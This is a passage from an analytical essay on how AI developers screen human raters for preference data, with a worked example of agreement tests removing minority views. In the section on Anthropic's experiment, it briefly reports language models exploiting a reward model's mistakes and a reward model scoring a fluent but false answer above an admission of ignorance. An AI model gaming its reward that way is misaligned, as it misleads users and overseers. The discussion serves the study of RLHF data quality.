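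It seems more likely that the tests covered both groups. Meta's phrase about different tasks is the only statement that directly addresses the question, and the order of topics in an appendix is weak evidence against it. Chalkidis is also inconsistent on the point, since the survey elsewhere counts Llama 2 among the few projects where candidates had to show agreement with the developers before they started work. Still, Meta's phrase doesn't establish that every rater passed every test, because Meta could have required the ranking tests for one job and the writing tests for another.

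Meta's tests had the strictest published agreement requirement among the five projects. If only demonstration writers took those tests, the requirement did not directly affect Meta's comparisons, and Meta has published nothing about how it chose the people who made the comparisons.

Even if all of Meta's raters took the tests, other people supplied some of the comparisons. Meta combined its own data with samples from public datasets, which contained about 1.5 million comparisons. The largest dataset came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users vote on answers. Meta also trained its safety reward model on all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so Anthropic's choice of crowdworkers affected a Meta model. Anthropic had itself first trained its reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on comparisons from Wikipedia. If a developer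 also uses other people's data, its screening test covers only some of the people whose judgments shape its reward model.

### What developers have published since

Chalkidis read the published papers, technical reports and system cards (documents describing a model's capabilities and safety testing) for six families of models from five companies. The survey covers ten questions, one of them about how developers hire, select and prepare raters. Nearly all the detailed answers to that question come from 2022 and 2023. The later documents contain much less:

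- **GPT (OpenAI):** no further information on selecting raters after InstructGPT, from GPT-4 through to GPT-5.
- **Claude (Anthropic):** with Claude 3, Anthropic reported that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing the better output. It made a similar statement for Claude 4.
- **Gemini (Google):** for "certain" data projects, Google considers diversity of age, ethnicity and gender presentation. It doesn't specify whether these include comparisons.
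- **Gemma (Google):** human raters supplied pairs of preferences, with no details about the raters.
- **Llama (Meta):** nothing on selection for Llama 3 or Llama 4, although Meta reports that Llama 3's raters could edit the answer they preferred.
- **Qwen (Alibaba):** annotators ranked answers, with no details about who they were.

Chalkidis offers several explanations for the decline: developers now use their reports mainly to present test results and new abilities, they may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on feedback from AI. Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy. The InstructGPT paper remains a decent guide to current practice if a developer still uses its procedure and sees no reason to describe it again, but not if AI has taken over most of the comparisons.

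The survey is a working paper by one person, and it contains at least one mistake. Chalkidis wonders how OpenAI could have collected preferences from its customers without training them, but the customers supplied only prompts, and OpenAI's hired raters ranked the answers. This mistake doesn't affect the finding about later reports, which rests on information missing from many documents. The newest model in the survey is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the survey doesn't cover what developers have disclosed in 2026.

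### A fuller account from Poland

Six research institutions built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, with government funding. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection of raters in more detail than any of the later reports in Chalkidis's survey. About 40% of the raters worked for the institutions, and the rest came through an outside company. Seventy people applied for the external jobs.

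Candidates scored models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and fairness. They corrected flawed answers, wrote better ones where necessary, and briefly explained their low scores and corrections. The project selected people for consistency with gold labels, clear explanations and knowledge of the subject. Asking for explanations is a good idea because they can show whether a candidate misread an answer or has a sensible objection to the gold label.

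Every rater, internal or external, then judged 100 items with gold labels and received individual feedback. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could start work. As in OpenAI's earlier summarization project, this stage both trained and tested raters on the project's standards.

The writing tasks also matched the work, because PLLuM's raters sometimes had to write even when comparing answers. If none of the four answers to a prompt was satisfactory, they wrote their own, which then ranked first. This fifth answer raised the maximum number of pairs from six to ten. The dataset's 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 pairs, or 6.3 each, which implies that raters added an answer in at least 7% of the rankings.

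Kocoń and colleagues still leave out several of the eight facts, including the number of people selected, the level of agreement required, whether anyone could retake the test, and pass rates by group. They also don't publish a pass mark, which OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta each gave for at least one project. They do publish the number of applicants, which those three companies left out.

The developers also disclose that only staff at NASK, one of the six institutions, judged controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts, a restriction that may have mattered more than the test. The stated aims were to protect outside raters from distressing material and to give difficult cases to people with legal and ethical training. The dataset contains about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples, so NASK staff supplied all the judgments on the topics where Poles are most likely to disagree, and outside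 raters had no say on them even if they passed every test.

Some 2025 projects have published details of how they chose people to work on evaluation rather than training. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) devote an appendix of *Eye of Judgement* to how they selected, trained and examined the experts behind POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian-language models. They also report paying $10.73 an hour for writing its tasks. But those experts built a test for finished models, so their selection is not evidence about who supplies comparisons for reward models.

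### When a report doesn't mention screening

A developer that publishes nothing about screening may still screen its raters, or its vendor may screen them without telling the developer much about the method. Anthropic says that outside platforms engage and manage its workers, which is consistent with screening by a vendor but doesn't show that the platforms test anyone.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that data from different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different" performance in the trained model. They don't explain how much of the difference came from the raters and how much from their instructions, pay or the checking of their work. If Meta had published each vendor's selection method with the results, other developers could have started to separate these causes.

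AI feedback makes a missing description of rater screening harder to interpret, because there is no rater to screen when a model makes the comparison. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, replaces some human feedback with the output of a model that has been given written principles. For GPT-4, OpenAI added machine-made comparisons about invented facts to those from people. Chalkidis found no explanation of how OpenAI used human data for GPT-5 or how Anthropic used it for Claude 4, and raises the possibility that they used none. But Anthropic's statement about its data workers suggests that people were still comparing answers for Claude.

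Chalkidis also cites reports that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. People could still have made most of the comparisons, since raters can rank answers that models wrote, as they did for InstructGPT. Outsiders need to know what share of the comparisons people made to judge whether screening matters for a new model, and few recent reports include that number.

Rater selection can also affect data that no person has labelled. A model that learned to judge answers from human comparisons may reproduce the preferences of raters whom a developer screened years earlier.

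## How selecting for agreement changes the preferences collected

None of the five projects published figures showing how screening changed the preferences collected, but a worked example can show how large the change could be. Its size depends heavily on why candidates disagree with the researchers, which an agreement score doesn't record.

### Four ways to lose the same mark

Suppose a user who takes insulin asks for a plan for a five-day fast. In one reply, the model declines and tells the user to see a doctor first. In the other, it gives a plan with a warning about low blood sugar. The researchers prefer the first reply, so a candidate who prefers the second loses a mark.

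The candidate may have skimmed the prompt and missed the word "insulin", or thought the instructions told them to reward whichever reply did what the user asked. They may not know how dangerous fasting on insulin can be. Or they may know all this and believe that an adult who has had a clear warning is entitled to the plan.

Real rater pools contain people who disagree with the majority for different reasons. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) studied crowdworkers who disagreed with the majority when labelling toxic comments, and found spammers, people who made occasional mistakes, and people who interpreted the comments differently.

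Rejecting a candidate for disagreeing makes most sense if the candidate was careless. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering out raters who didn't follow the instructions, but improving the instructions if they were ambiguous or if the answer depends on a rater's values.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical version of the distinction. They write what rater $i$ believes to be the right label for item $j$ as

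$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that raters share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's stable departure from it. The label the rater actually gives also depends on how difficult the item is, on the rater's general habits, and on passing conditions such as tiredness. An agreement score lumps all of these together.

### When the test removes a view

Suppose that 70% of candidates agree with the researchers on 80% of items, and the other 30% agree on 65%. These agreement rates are realistic, since Stiennon and colleagues report rates from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the most difficult comparisons, to about 85%.

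In this version of the example, everyone reads carefully. The larger group shares the researchers' preference for caution, while the smaller group thinks users should get direct answers with warnings. The developer draws 40 items at random from a large bank and passes anyone who agrees with the researchers on at least 30, the 75% that OpenAI used as its soft cutoff.

The binomial calculation used for the earlier tests gives pass rates of about 84% for the cautious group and 12% for the direct group. Out of 1,000 candidates, 587 of the 700 cautious ones pass and 36 of the 300 direct ones do. The direct group makes up 30% of the candidates but about 6% of those who pass.

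Now take a contested item like the one about fasting, where 90% of the cautious group and 20% of the direct group favour the cautious reply. Support for that reply in the whole pool is

$$\text{before: } 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.69$$

$$\text{after: } 0.94 \times 0.90 + 0.06 \times 0.20 \approx 0.86$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cautious reply's reward margin equals the log odds of these figures, so it rises from about 0.8 to about 1.8.

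The cautious reply would have won without screening, but its larger lead makes the trained model favor it more strongly. At the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model's odds of giving one reply over another equal its starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that began equally likely to give either reply would give the direct one about 17% of the time if trained on the unscreened pool's preferences, and less than 3% of the time if trained on the screened pool's.

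Screening can change which reply wins on closer items. If only 60% of the cautious group favoured the cautious reply, that reply's support would rise from 48% before screening to 58% after.

Majority voting can have a similar effect later in the process. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that majority voting discards minority ratings non-randomly, which moves the estimated average away from the population average.

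### When the same test removes noise

If a careless group replaces the direct one, the same proportion of its members pass. They judge 30% of items as the researchers do and toss a coin on the other 70%, which take more effort, so they match the researchers on 65% of items, as the direct group did. On the contested item, half of them favour the cautious reply.

| | Smaller group has a different view | Smaller group is careless |
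|---|---|---|
| Share of the smaller group that passes | 12% | 12% |
| Its share of the pool after the test | 6% | 6% |
| Support for the cautious reply, before | 69% | 78% |
| Support for the cautious reply, after | 86% | 88% |
| Lead in reward, before | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Lead in reward, after | 1.81 | 1.96 |

If the raters in the smaller group are careless, the test works as intended, because it raises the pool's support for the cautious reply from 78% to 88%, close to the 90% among people who read the replies. If they instead have a different view, the same test nearly eliminates an opinion that most of them sincerely hold.

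The two situations look almost identical after screening. A developer who collected 100 judgments of this item from screened raters would expect 86 votes for the cautious reply in one case and 88 in the other, and chance typically moves the count by three or four. To find out what the test removed, the developer needs more evidence about the raters who failed it.

### Telling dissent from carelessness

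A developer can ask questions again, as in the earlier example of guessing, and can save time by asking only the ones a candidate got wrong. A typical member of either smaller group gets 14 of the 40 wrong. If asked those 14 again a few weeks later, a perfectly consistent dissenter would repeat all 14 answers, while someone answering by coin toss would repeat about seven.

Real people are less consistent. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same label only 74% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier raters disagreed, which are probably the hardest to label consistently, but the items a candidate misses are likely to be similar. At that rate, a sincere dissenter would repeat about ten of the 14 answers, and someone answering by coin toss would repeat at least ten one time in eleven.

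The researchers had also hoped that people would disagree with each other but stay consistent with themselves on subjective texts, and change their own answers on ambiguous ones. Their experiment didn't confirm this. Even the two experts who sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward often disagreed about which category a text belonged in.

Raters can be more consistent with themselves on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people score the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale, then showed them some of the same pairs much later in reverse order. Every new score was within one point of the old one, whereas random scores would be that close only 52% of the time. Despite this consistency, different raters agreed with each other only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity).

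Reversing the order of the replies matters because careless raters don't always answer at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and that the spammers who stood out tended to give unusually fixed answers. A rater who always picks the reply on the left will look perfectly consistent until the developer swaps the replies, but swapping them won't expose a rater who always picks the longer one.

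Inconsistency doesn't prove carelessness either. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The paper classes this as a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion but has to give one. Even a careful rater could have no settled view of a greeting. A developer should therefore test consistency by repeating items on which people could reasonably hold an opinion.

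Repetition also takes time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make people tired and careless, which would produce some of the inconsistency the developer is trying to detect.

Factual control items test for carelessness more directly. Each is a pair in which one reply contains a plain mistake, such as a wrong sum, so the candidate's values don't affect the answer. A careful candidate should get nearly all of them right. The mistake needs to be about as hard to spot as the differences in the real work, or careless candidates will pass too. Controls on several subjects can also show that a candidate is careful but knows little about one of them, such as medicine.

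Controls such as attention checks don't catch all inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who had passed attention checks but scored one request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a very similar request at 0.

### Asking for reasons

Written reasons are the most informative check because they can distinguish misunderstanding from a difference in values. Repeated items only test consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

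In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four people labelled whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

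In one item, people read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, then judged whether they could cost as much as $5. One person answered yes and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four reviewers later rejected this, including the person who wrote it. Another person said the statements contradicted each other because the text gave a price in cents. That person later changed their mind, but two of the other reviewers thought the explanation made sense.

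People rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own explanations. After the researchers removed those, the average item still had 1.5 different labels, which means much of the original disagreement was not due to careless mistakes.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data using two definitions of an error. When they counted departures from the consensus label, errors varied much more between items than between people. When they counted answers that people later rejected as their own mistakes, nearly all the systematic variation was between people. Four people are too few to measure this precisely, but the result suggests that agreement scores partly reflect which items a candidate happened to get, and that people's later judgments of their own answers are a better guide to how careful they are.

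Each person spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and 15 hours reviewing them, so a 40-item test would take more than three hours at that rate. A sensible way to save time is to collect a short reason for every answer and read only those for missed items. A developer could also ask for reasons only on missed items, but people who explain an answer afterwards may invent a reason they didn't have at the time, and being asked about an item hints that the answer was wrong.

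If the researchers accept only the raters' reasons they find persuasive, they are testing for agreement again. A fairer standard is whether the reason fits the replies and the instructions.

### Looking for a pattern in the misses

The developer can also compare the rejected candidates' answers with each other. Two careless candidates who toss coins on the same 28 items will each miss about 14, with about seven misses in common, while two dissenters who each miss 14 because they hold exactly the same view will miss the same 14. If many rejected candidates chose the same "wrong" answers, they may share a view or a misreading of the instructions, or the answer key may be wrong.

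In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, roughly 80% in one group and 20% in another, who answered at random some of the time. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume one right answer per item got worse at recovering the smaller group's opinions. A model that also used each rater's group membership recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar method without group membership.

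In the simulation, everyone in a group held the same opinion on every item, which favours this approach. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that real disagreement may come largely from individuals' reactions to particular items, and less from their backgrounds or from the items alone. A developer who sorted rejected candidates only by age or ethnicity could therefore miss a view that those candidates shared.

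The table sets out what each check would probably show. Real candidates may fit more than one column.

| Check | Careless | Misunderstood the task | Lacks knowledge | Has different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed items again, replies swapped | Many answers change | Same answers | Some answers change | Mostly the same answers |
| Factual controls | Misses on any subject | Few misses | Misses on one subject | Few misses |
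| Written reasons | Vague, or don't fit the replies | Rely on a rule that isn't in the instructions | Contain a factual mistake | Accept the facts but weigh them differently |
| Pattern of misses | Items that take effort | Items where the misread rule matters | One subject | One contested question |

### When screening changes little and when it changes a lot

For any item, the change in the pool's support for a reply is

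$$(\text{smaller group's share before} - \text{share after}) \times (\text{difference in support between the groups})$$

On the contested item, the change is 0.24 × 0.70, or about 17 percentage points. If either factor is close to zero, the test hardly changes the preferences collected.

The difference in support is close to zero on uncontested items. Nearly everybody prefers a correct sum to a wrong one, so it doesn't matter which careful raters judge the sums. The difference can also be small if people disagree about different things in the test than in the work. A test that rejects people for disliking bullet points will affect judgments about medical caution only if the two preferences are correlated.

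The smaller group's share depends on the pass mark. The next table repeats the example for several pass marks on the 40-item test, with the direct group as the smaller one.

| Pass mark | Cautious group passes | Direct group passes | Direct group's share of the pool | Lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 30% | 0.80 |
| 60% | Over 99% | 80% | 25% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 96% | 31% | 12% | 1.47 |
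| 75% | 84% | 12% | 6% | 1.81 |
| 80% | 59% | 3% | 2% | 2.04 |

A 60% pass mark has little effect on the contested item, but it lets through 80% of the smaller group even if that group is careless. No pass mark based on agreement alone can be both strict with careless raters and lenient with dissenters.

The effect also depends on the gap between the groups' agreement rates. The example assumed 15 points, which is large for a difference in values. If the direct group agreed with the researchers on 75% of items, 58% of its members would pass the 30-item mark. The group's share would fall only to 23%, and the lead in reward would rise from 0.80 to 1.04. Rastogi and colleagues' results suggest that small gaps may be more typical, at least for differences linked to background.

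Small gaps can grow if a developer fills the test with contested items, since the groups differ on those. A test of clear items carries less of this risk. Repeated selection also adds up. In the original example, a second independent test with the same pass mark would reduce the direct group to less than 1% of the pool. Later dismissing raters for low agreement with the researchers would also reduce that group's share.

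### Why higher agreement doesn't make the labels more valid

After screening, a developer will usually find that raters agree with each other more often. If a share $s$ of the pool favours one of two replies, two raters chosen at random agree with probability

$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

On the contested item, agreement rises from 57% to 76% when the test removes the direct group, and from 66% to 78% when it removes the careless group. The increase is larger in the first case, where the test removed raters with a sincere view.

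Agreement increases after screening because the people chosen answer alike. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 when they kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three people accepted. Removing answers that other people reject tends to raise agreement, whether or not those answers were mistakes.

Labels are valid if they measure what the developer set out to measure, but raters can agree for unrelated reasons. If a confident tone sways the researchers, their answer key will favour candidates with the same bias, and the reward model will learn that bias from those raters' labels.

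Dataset builders have a practical reason to report high agreement. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), an interview study, reports that reviewers of dataset papers may ask for agreement figures and treat low ones as a sign of poor data, even when the dataset is meant to capture disagreement.

To check validity, a developer has to compare raters' choices with something outside the rater pool, such as known errors in the replies or the choices of the people who will use the model. If the users in the example split between caution and directness as the candidates did, screening raises agreement between raters on the contested item by 19 percentage points but moves their support for the cautious reply 17 points away from the users' level.

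## What the evidence shows about the effect of screening

In the worked example, a test of agreement with researchers cut one group from 30% of the pool to 6%. The example can't show whether real tests have a similar effect. OpenAI came fairly close to measuring this effect when it hired some of InstructGPT's raters without testing them.

### The raters who took no test

OpenAI used these held-out raters, who came from the same vendors as the training raters, to test whether people whose choices had not trained InstructGPT would also like its outputs. The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models had not simply overfitted to the training raters.

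The two groups differed more in how often their members agreed with each other.

| InstructGPT raters | Took the screening test | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training raters | Yes | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Held-out raters | No | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

The untested raters agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did, by 4.7 percentage points. This gap is probably too large to be chance, although a few people made many of the judgments, so the true margins of error may be wider than the published ones.

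Selecting raters for agreement with researchers should, if anything, make them agree more with each other, so something else must have differed between the groups. The most likely difference is how hard the pairs were to judge. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether both agreement rates come from the same comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between answers from similar models, while the held-out raters were brought in to compare different models, whose answers are often easier to tell apart. In OpenAI's summarization project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the closest pairs to about 80% on clearly unequal ones. At those rates, the whole gap could arise if the share of easy pairs were only about 30 percentage points higher for the held-out raters.

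The training raters may also have been more varied, because OpenAI chose them partly for the range of topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Or the held-out raters may all have used the same shortcut, such as favouring longer answers.

These figures don't show that testing makes raters agree less, but they give no evidence that it makes them agree more. OpenAI selected its training raters for agreement with researchers. The most useful figure would be how often each group agreed with researchers once the work began, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report it, so it is unclear whether the test achieved even its immediate aim.

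### Why both groups preferred InstructGPT

GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When OpenAI's researchers asked it what a list called C was for in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph that was nearly right. A rater's views on caution, politics or personal freedom have no bearing on the choice between these two answers.

The largest InstructGPT model beat the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, give or take three points. Two groups of raters could disagree sharply about contested prompts and still produce almost the same overall figure, because

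$$\text{gap in win rate} = \text{share of contested prompts} \times \text{gap on those prompts}$$

About 7% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model were marked as sensitive. Suppose the evaluation had the same share, and that 80% of one group but 20% of the other preferred InstructGPT's answers to those prompts. The groups' overall win rates would then differ by only about four points. If each rate has a margin of error of three points, the difference between them has a margin of about four, so the evaluation could miss a disagreement this large on sensitive prompts.

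A better test would compare two versions of InstructGPT that followed instructions equally well but differed in how readily they refused requests. Raters would then have to choose between them based on values.

The held-out raters also had a lot in common with the training raters, since both groups were doing paid work for OpenAI. If they also had the same instructions, the paid work and the instructions could have produced similar preferences in people who would have chosen differently as users. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that researchers still need to study broader groups of users, as well as prompts on which people disagree.

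### Five groups who had all passed

In another experiment, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and measured how well the model predicted the choices of the fifth. It repeated this until each group had been left out once, using three random starting points each time. This experiment did not test screening, though it is easy to mistake for one that did.

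The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. Guessing would get 50%, so with new raters the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. Most of what they learned therefore applied to other raters, and a small part was specific to the raters who supplied the training data.

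But the experiment divided the training raters into five groups, and OpenAI had selected all of them with the same test. If that test had removed everyone who favoured direct answers over cautious ones, none of the groups would have included such people, and the reward models would still have predicted each group's preferences well.

OpenAI could have tested screening by training a reward model on the screened raters and measuring how well it predicted the unscreened ones. Even then, overall accuracy might have changed little despite a large effect on some items. In the earlier example about fasting on insulin, 86% of the screened pool and 69% of the unscreened pool preferred the cautious reply. A reward model that always favoured caution would be 17 points less accurate on that item for the unscreened pool. If items like it made up 5% of the data, overall accuracy would fall by less than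 one point, which is smaller than the drop OpenAI found between groups of screened raters. To show the effect, OpenAI would have to report the results for contested items separately.

Anthropic ran a related experiment by dividing comparisons instead of people. It trained one reward model on each half of its data, then trained language models against the first and scored them with the second. According to Bai and colleagues, the two reward models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, then separated as the language models began to exploit the first reward model's mistakes. This is a good way to detect mistakes that depend on how the comparisons were split, but it can't detect a preference shared across the whole pool of crowdworkers, because the same people supplied both halves.

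### A reward model that agreed with researchers more than its raters did

On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The researchers agreed slightly more often with Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained on those crowdworkers' preferences.

Averaging can explain why a reward model agrees with an evaluator more than the crowdworkers who labeled its training data do. Crowdworkers make mistakes when they get tired, misread a reply, or click the wrong button. If these mistakes are unrelated, the reward model can't learn a pattern from them, so it learns what the crowdworkers' judgments have in common.

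The consensus model from the discussion of ranking tests gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If researchers and crowdworkers independently give the consensus answer about 75.5% of the time, they agree on 63% of items. A reward model that had learned the consensus perfectly would match the researchers on 75.5%. Anthropic's model matched the researchers on only slightly more than 63% of items, so under the consensus model it had removed some of the noise but far from all of it. The improvement could also be chance because there were so few examples, and Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unrepresentative.

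Developers can also deal with careless raters by having several people judge the same comparison and taking the majority choice. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority choice is right 84% of the time, so three mediocre raters can be about as accurate as one good one. Training on a larger number of single judgments works in a similar way. Collecting the extra judgments costs more than screening, but it doesn't require rejecting anyone for holding an unusual view.

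Averaging across raters doesn't correct mistakes they share. Although Anthropic had not filtered its raters for agreement, its reward model picked the better response 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that the company had built to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75% on that set in another project's test. But in all three comparisons where the reward model was confidently wrong, it scored a misleading answer that sounded thorough higher than an admission of ignorance.

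In the worst case, the prompt asked how American presidential elections work. One response apologized for not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win at 250 (it is 270). The reward model scored the second response much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote these responses, whereas the reward model was trained only on model-written text, so the example may have been unlike its training data. But the mistake also fits their report that crowdworkers often rewarded answers containing web addresses that didn't work. If most raters in a pool don't check facts, collecting more judgments from them won't fix the problem, but a screening test with planted factual errors might.

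### Comparing agreement rates between projects

It is tempting to look for the effect of screening in the published agreement rates. Anthropic didn't filter its crowdworkers for agreement and got 63% agreement with researchers, while OpenAI monitored WebGPT's raters for agreement and got 74%. There are several other possible reasons for a gap of this size:

- The pairs may have been harder, which by itself moved researchers' agreement by about 15 points in OpenAI's summarization project.
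- The number of options changes what guessing achieves. Sparrow's raters agreed on 67% of choices among three replies, which looks worse than the 73% that WebGPT's raters managed with two. After correction for chance, Sparrow's rate is about 0.50 and WebGPT's about 0.46.
- Projects treat ties differently. If people agree on 80% of clear pairs and 50% of near-ties, and a fifth of the pairs are near-ties, leaving those out raises agreement from 74% to 80%.
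- A few prolific raters can dominate a project's rate.
- Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much looser criteria than OpenAI gave WebGPT's raters.
- Pools change during a project. Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved over time, but also that experienced workers drifted towards more unusual conversations.

Any of these factors could produce a difference as large as the one a reader might attribute to screening. Following a single project over time removes some of them but introduces others.

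### A strict test that didn't carry over to the work

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of questions and answers built at Peking University. Most of the answers respond to deliberately harmful prompts. Raters labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and ranked answers to the same question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The data-labelling company AIJet Data recruited the raters. Candidates had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test, which is stricter than any pass mark that OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta published for the five projects. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed.

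These 70 people had passed a test of agreement, but the researchers rejected every batch of their work during the first two weeks. Agreement between raters and researchers was between 60% and 70%, and AIJet asked for urgent face-to-face meetings.

Much of the disagreement between raters and researchers was about the definition of "harmless". They differed on whether being false made an answer harmful, and on how a model should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The screening test either had too few questions like these or asked them in a form that was easier to answer.

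Ji and colleagues responded by having raters decide whether an answer was harmful in each of 14 categories, including privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, before ranking anything. They report that this raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose to between 88% and 92%.

The "15%" may mean percentage points or a relative increase. If it means percentage points, the new categories account for more than half of the roughly 25-point rise. If it means a 15% increase on a rate of about 65%, they account for about ten points. The raters also had two months of practice, frequent answers to their questions, and a strong incentive to learn what the researchers would accept. Ji and colleagues had no group that kept the old task, so they can't separate these effects. But the same raters improved greatly after they were hired, which no change to the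 entry test can explain.

The new guidelines settled the disputes by rule, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that everyone came to share the researchers' values. A false answer could still be "safe" unless the mistake concerned personal safety, law or morality. In one example from the guidelines, an answer says that Ukraine held a presidential election on 6 January 2021. Raters had to label it safe even if they thought that inventing an election was harmful. On controversial topics, the guidelines treated neutral answers that gave both sides as safe and strong opinions as unsafe.

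### Checking every batch

The researchers continued to select for agreement after hiring. They sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rule, the same pass mark and the same reduction from about 200 candidates to 70. The two papers come from the same university and share several authors, so they almost certainly describe one group of raters and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

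Dai and colleagues say they didn't ask for 100% because it was unrealistic, too expensive for the labelling company, and likely to introduce more of the research team's own biases. The concern about bias also applies to a 90% rule, though less strongly. If the researchers check 50 items, a careful rater who honestly disagrees with them on 15% of items has about a 22% chance of having a batch accepted. After several rejections, most people would presumably start to answer as the researchers would, so the rule can change the labels even if no one leaves the pool.

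The published agreement rates suggest where the screening rule had an effect. Two raters who each match the researchers on 90% of safe-or-unsafe labels must agree with each other on at least 80%, and would agree on 82% if their disagreements with the researchers were independent.

| Judgment | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% |
| Which answer is more helpful | 62.39% |
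| Which answer is more harmless | 60.91% |

The first rate is almost exactly what the 90% rule would produce. The other two are far too low for raters who each matched the researchers on 90% of choices. The strict test and the checks evidently made raters consistent about the safety labels, but their preferences between answers, which reward models learn from, varied nearly as much as those of people who only partly agree.

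This is some evidence that a demanding test need not produce raters who all judge alike. When the test and the checks cover explicit rules, raters can still disagree often about what the rules don't settle. The evidence doesn't show how much raters would have disagreed without the test, because nobody who failed it did the work. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in ways an agreement rate can't show.

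### Removing inconsistent raters

Some researchers propose selecting raters who agree with themselves, which seems fairer to careful raters who disagree with others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer removes the least consistent raters. Their paper, *Position*, is another version of the one that described the rater who gave "Hello" three different scores.

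PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Inconsistent raters were more permissive. The less consistent half gave harm scores that were on average 13.19 points lower than those of the more consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

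The paper's summary describes 13 points as the amount by which filtering shifts the average, but that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the pool. If filtering removes the less consistent half, the average rises by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. This is still a substantial change for a filter that doesn't measure raters' opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that inconsistent answers bias the data towards permissiveness. That may be right, but the scale could also produce part of the pattern. They count a rater as inconsistent when two similar prompts get scores at least 15 points apart. A rater who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never meet that threshold, however carelessly they read, while one who uses the middle of the scale has far more room to be inconsistent. If most raters with narrow ranges scored near the top,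 severe raters would appear more consistent even if they were no more careful.

The 18.6% should also be compared with the effect of removing people at random, which reverses some close votes too. If ten people split six to four on a prompt and a developer keeps five at random, the verdict changes 26% of the time. Larger groups are more stable, but Ghafouri and colleagues stress that the effect matters most with the small numbers of raters typical of RLHF.

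Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in people's consistency, though small effects remain possible. This reduces the concern that a consistency test would exclude a particular demographic group. It also suggests that developers can't identify inconsistent people from a questionnaire about these traits and would have to repeat questions instead.

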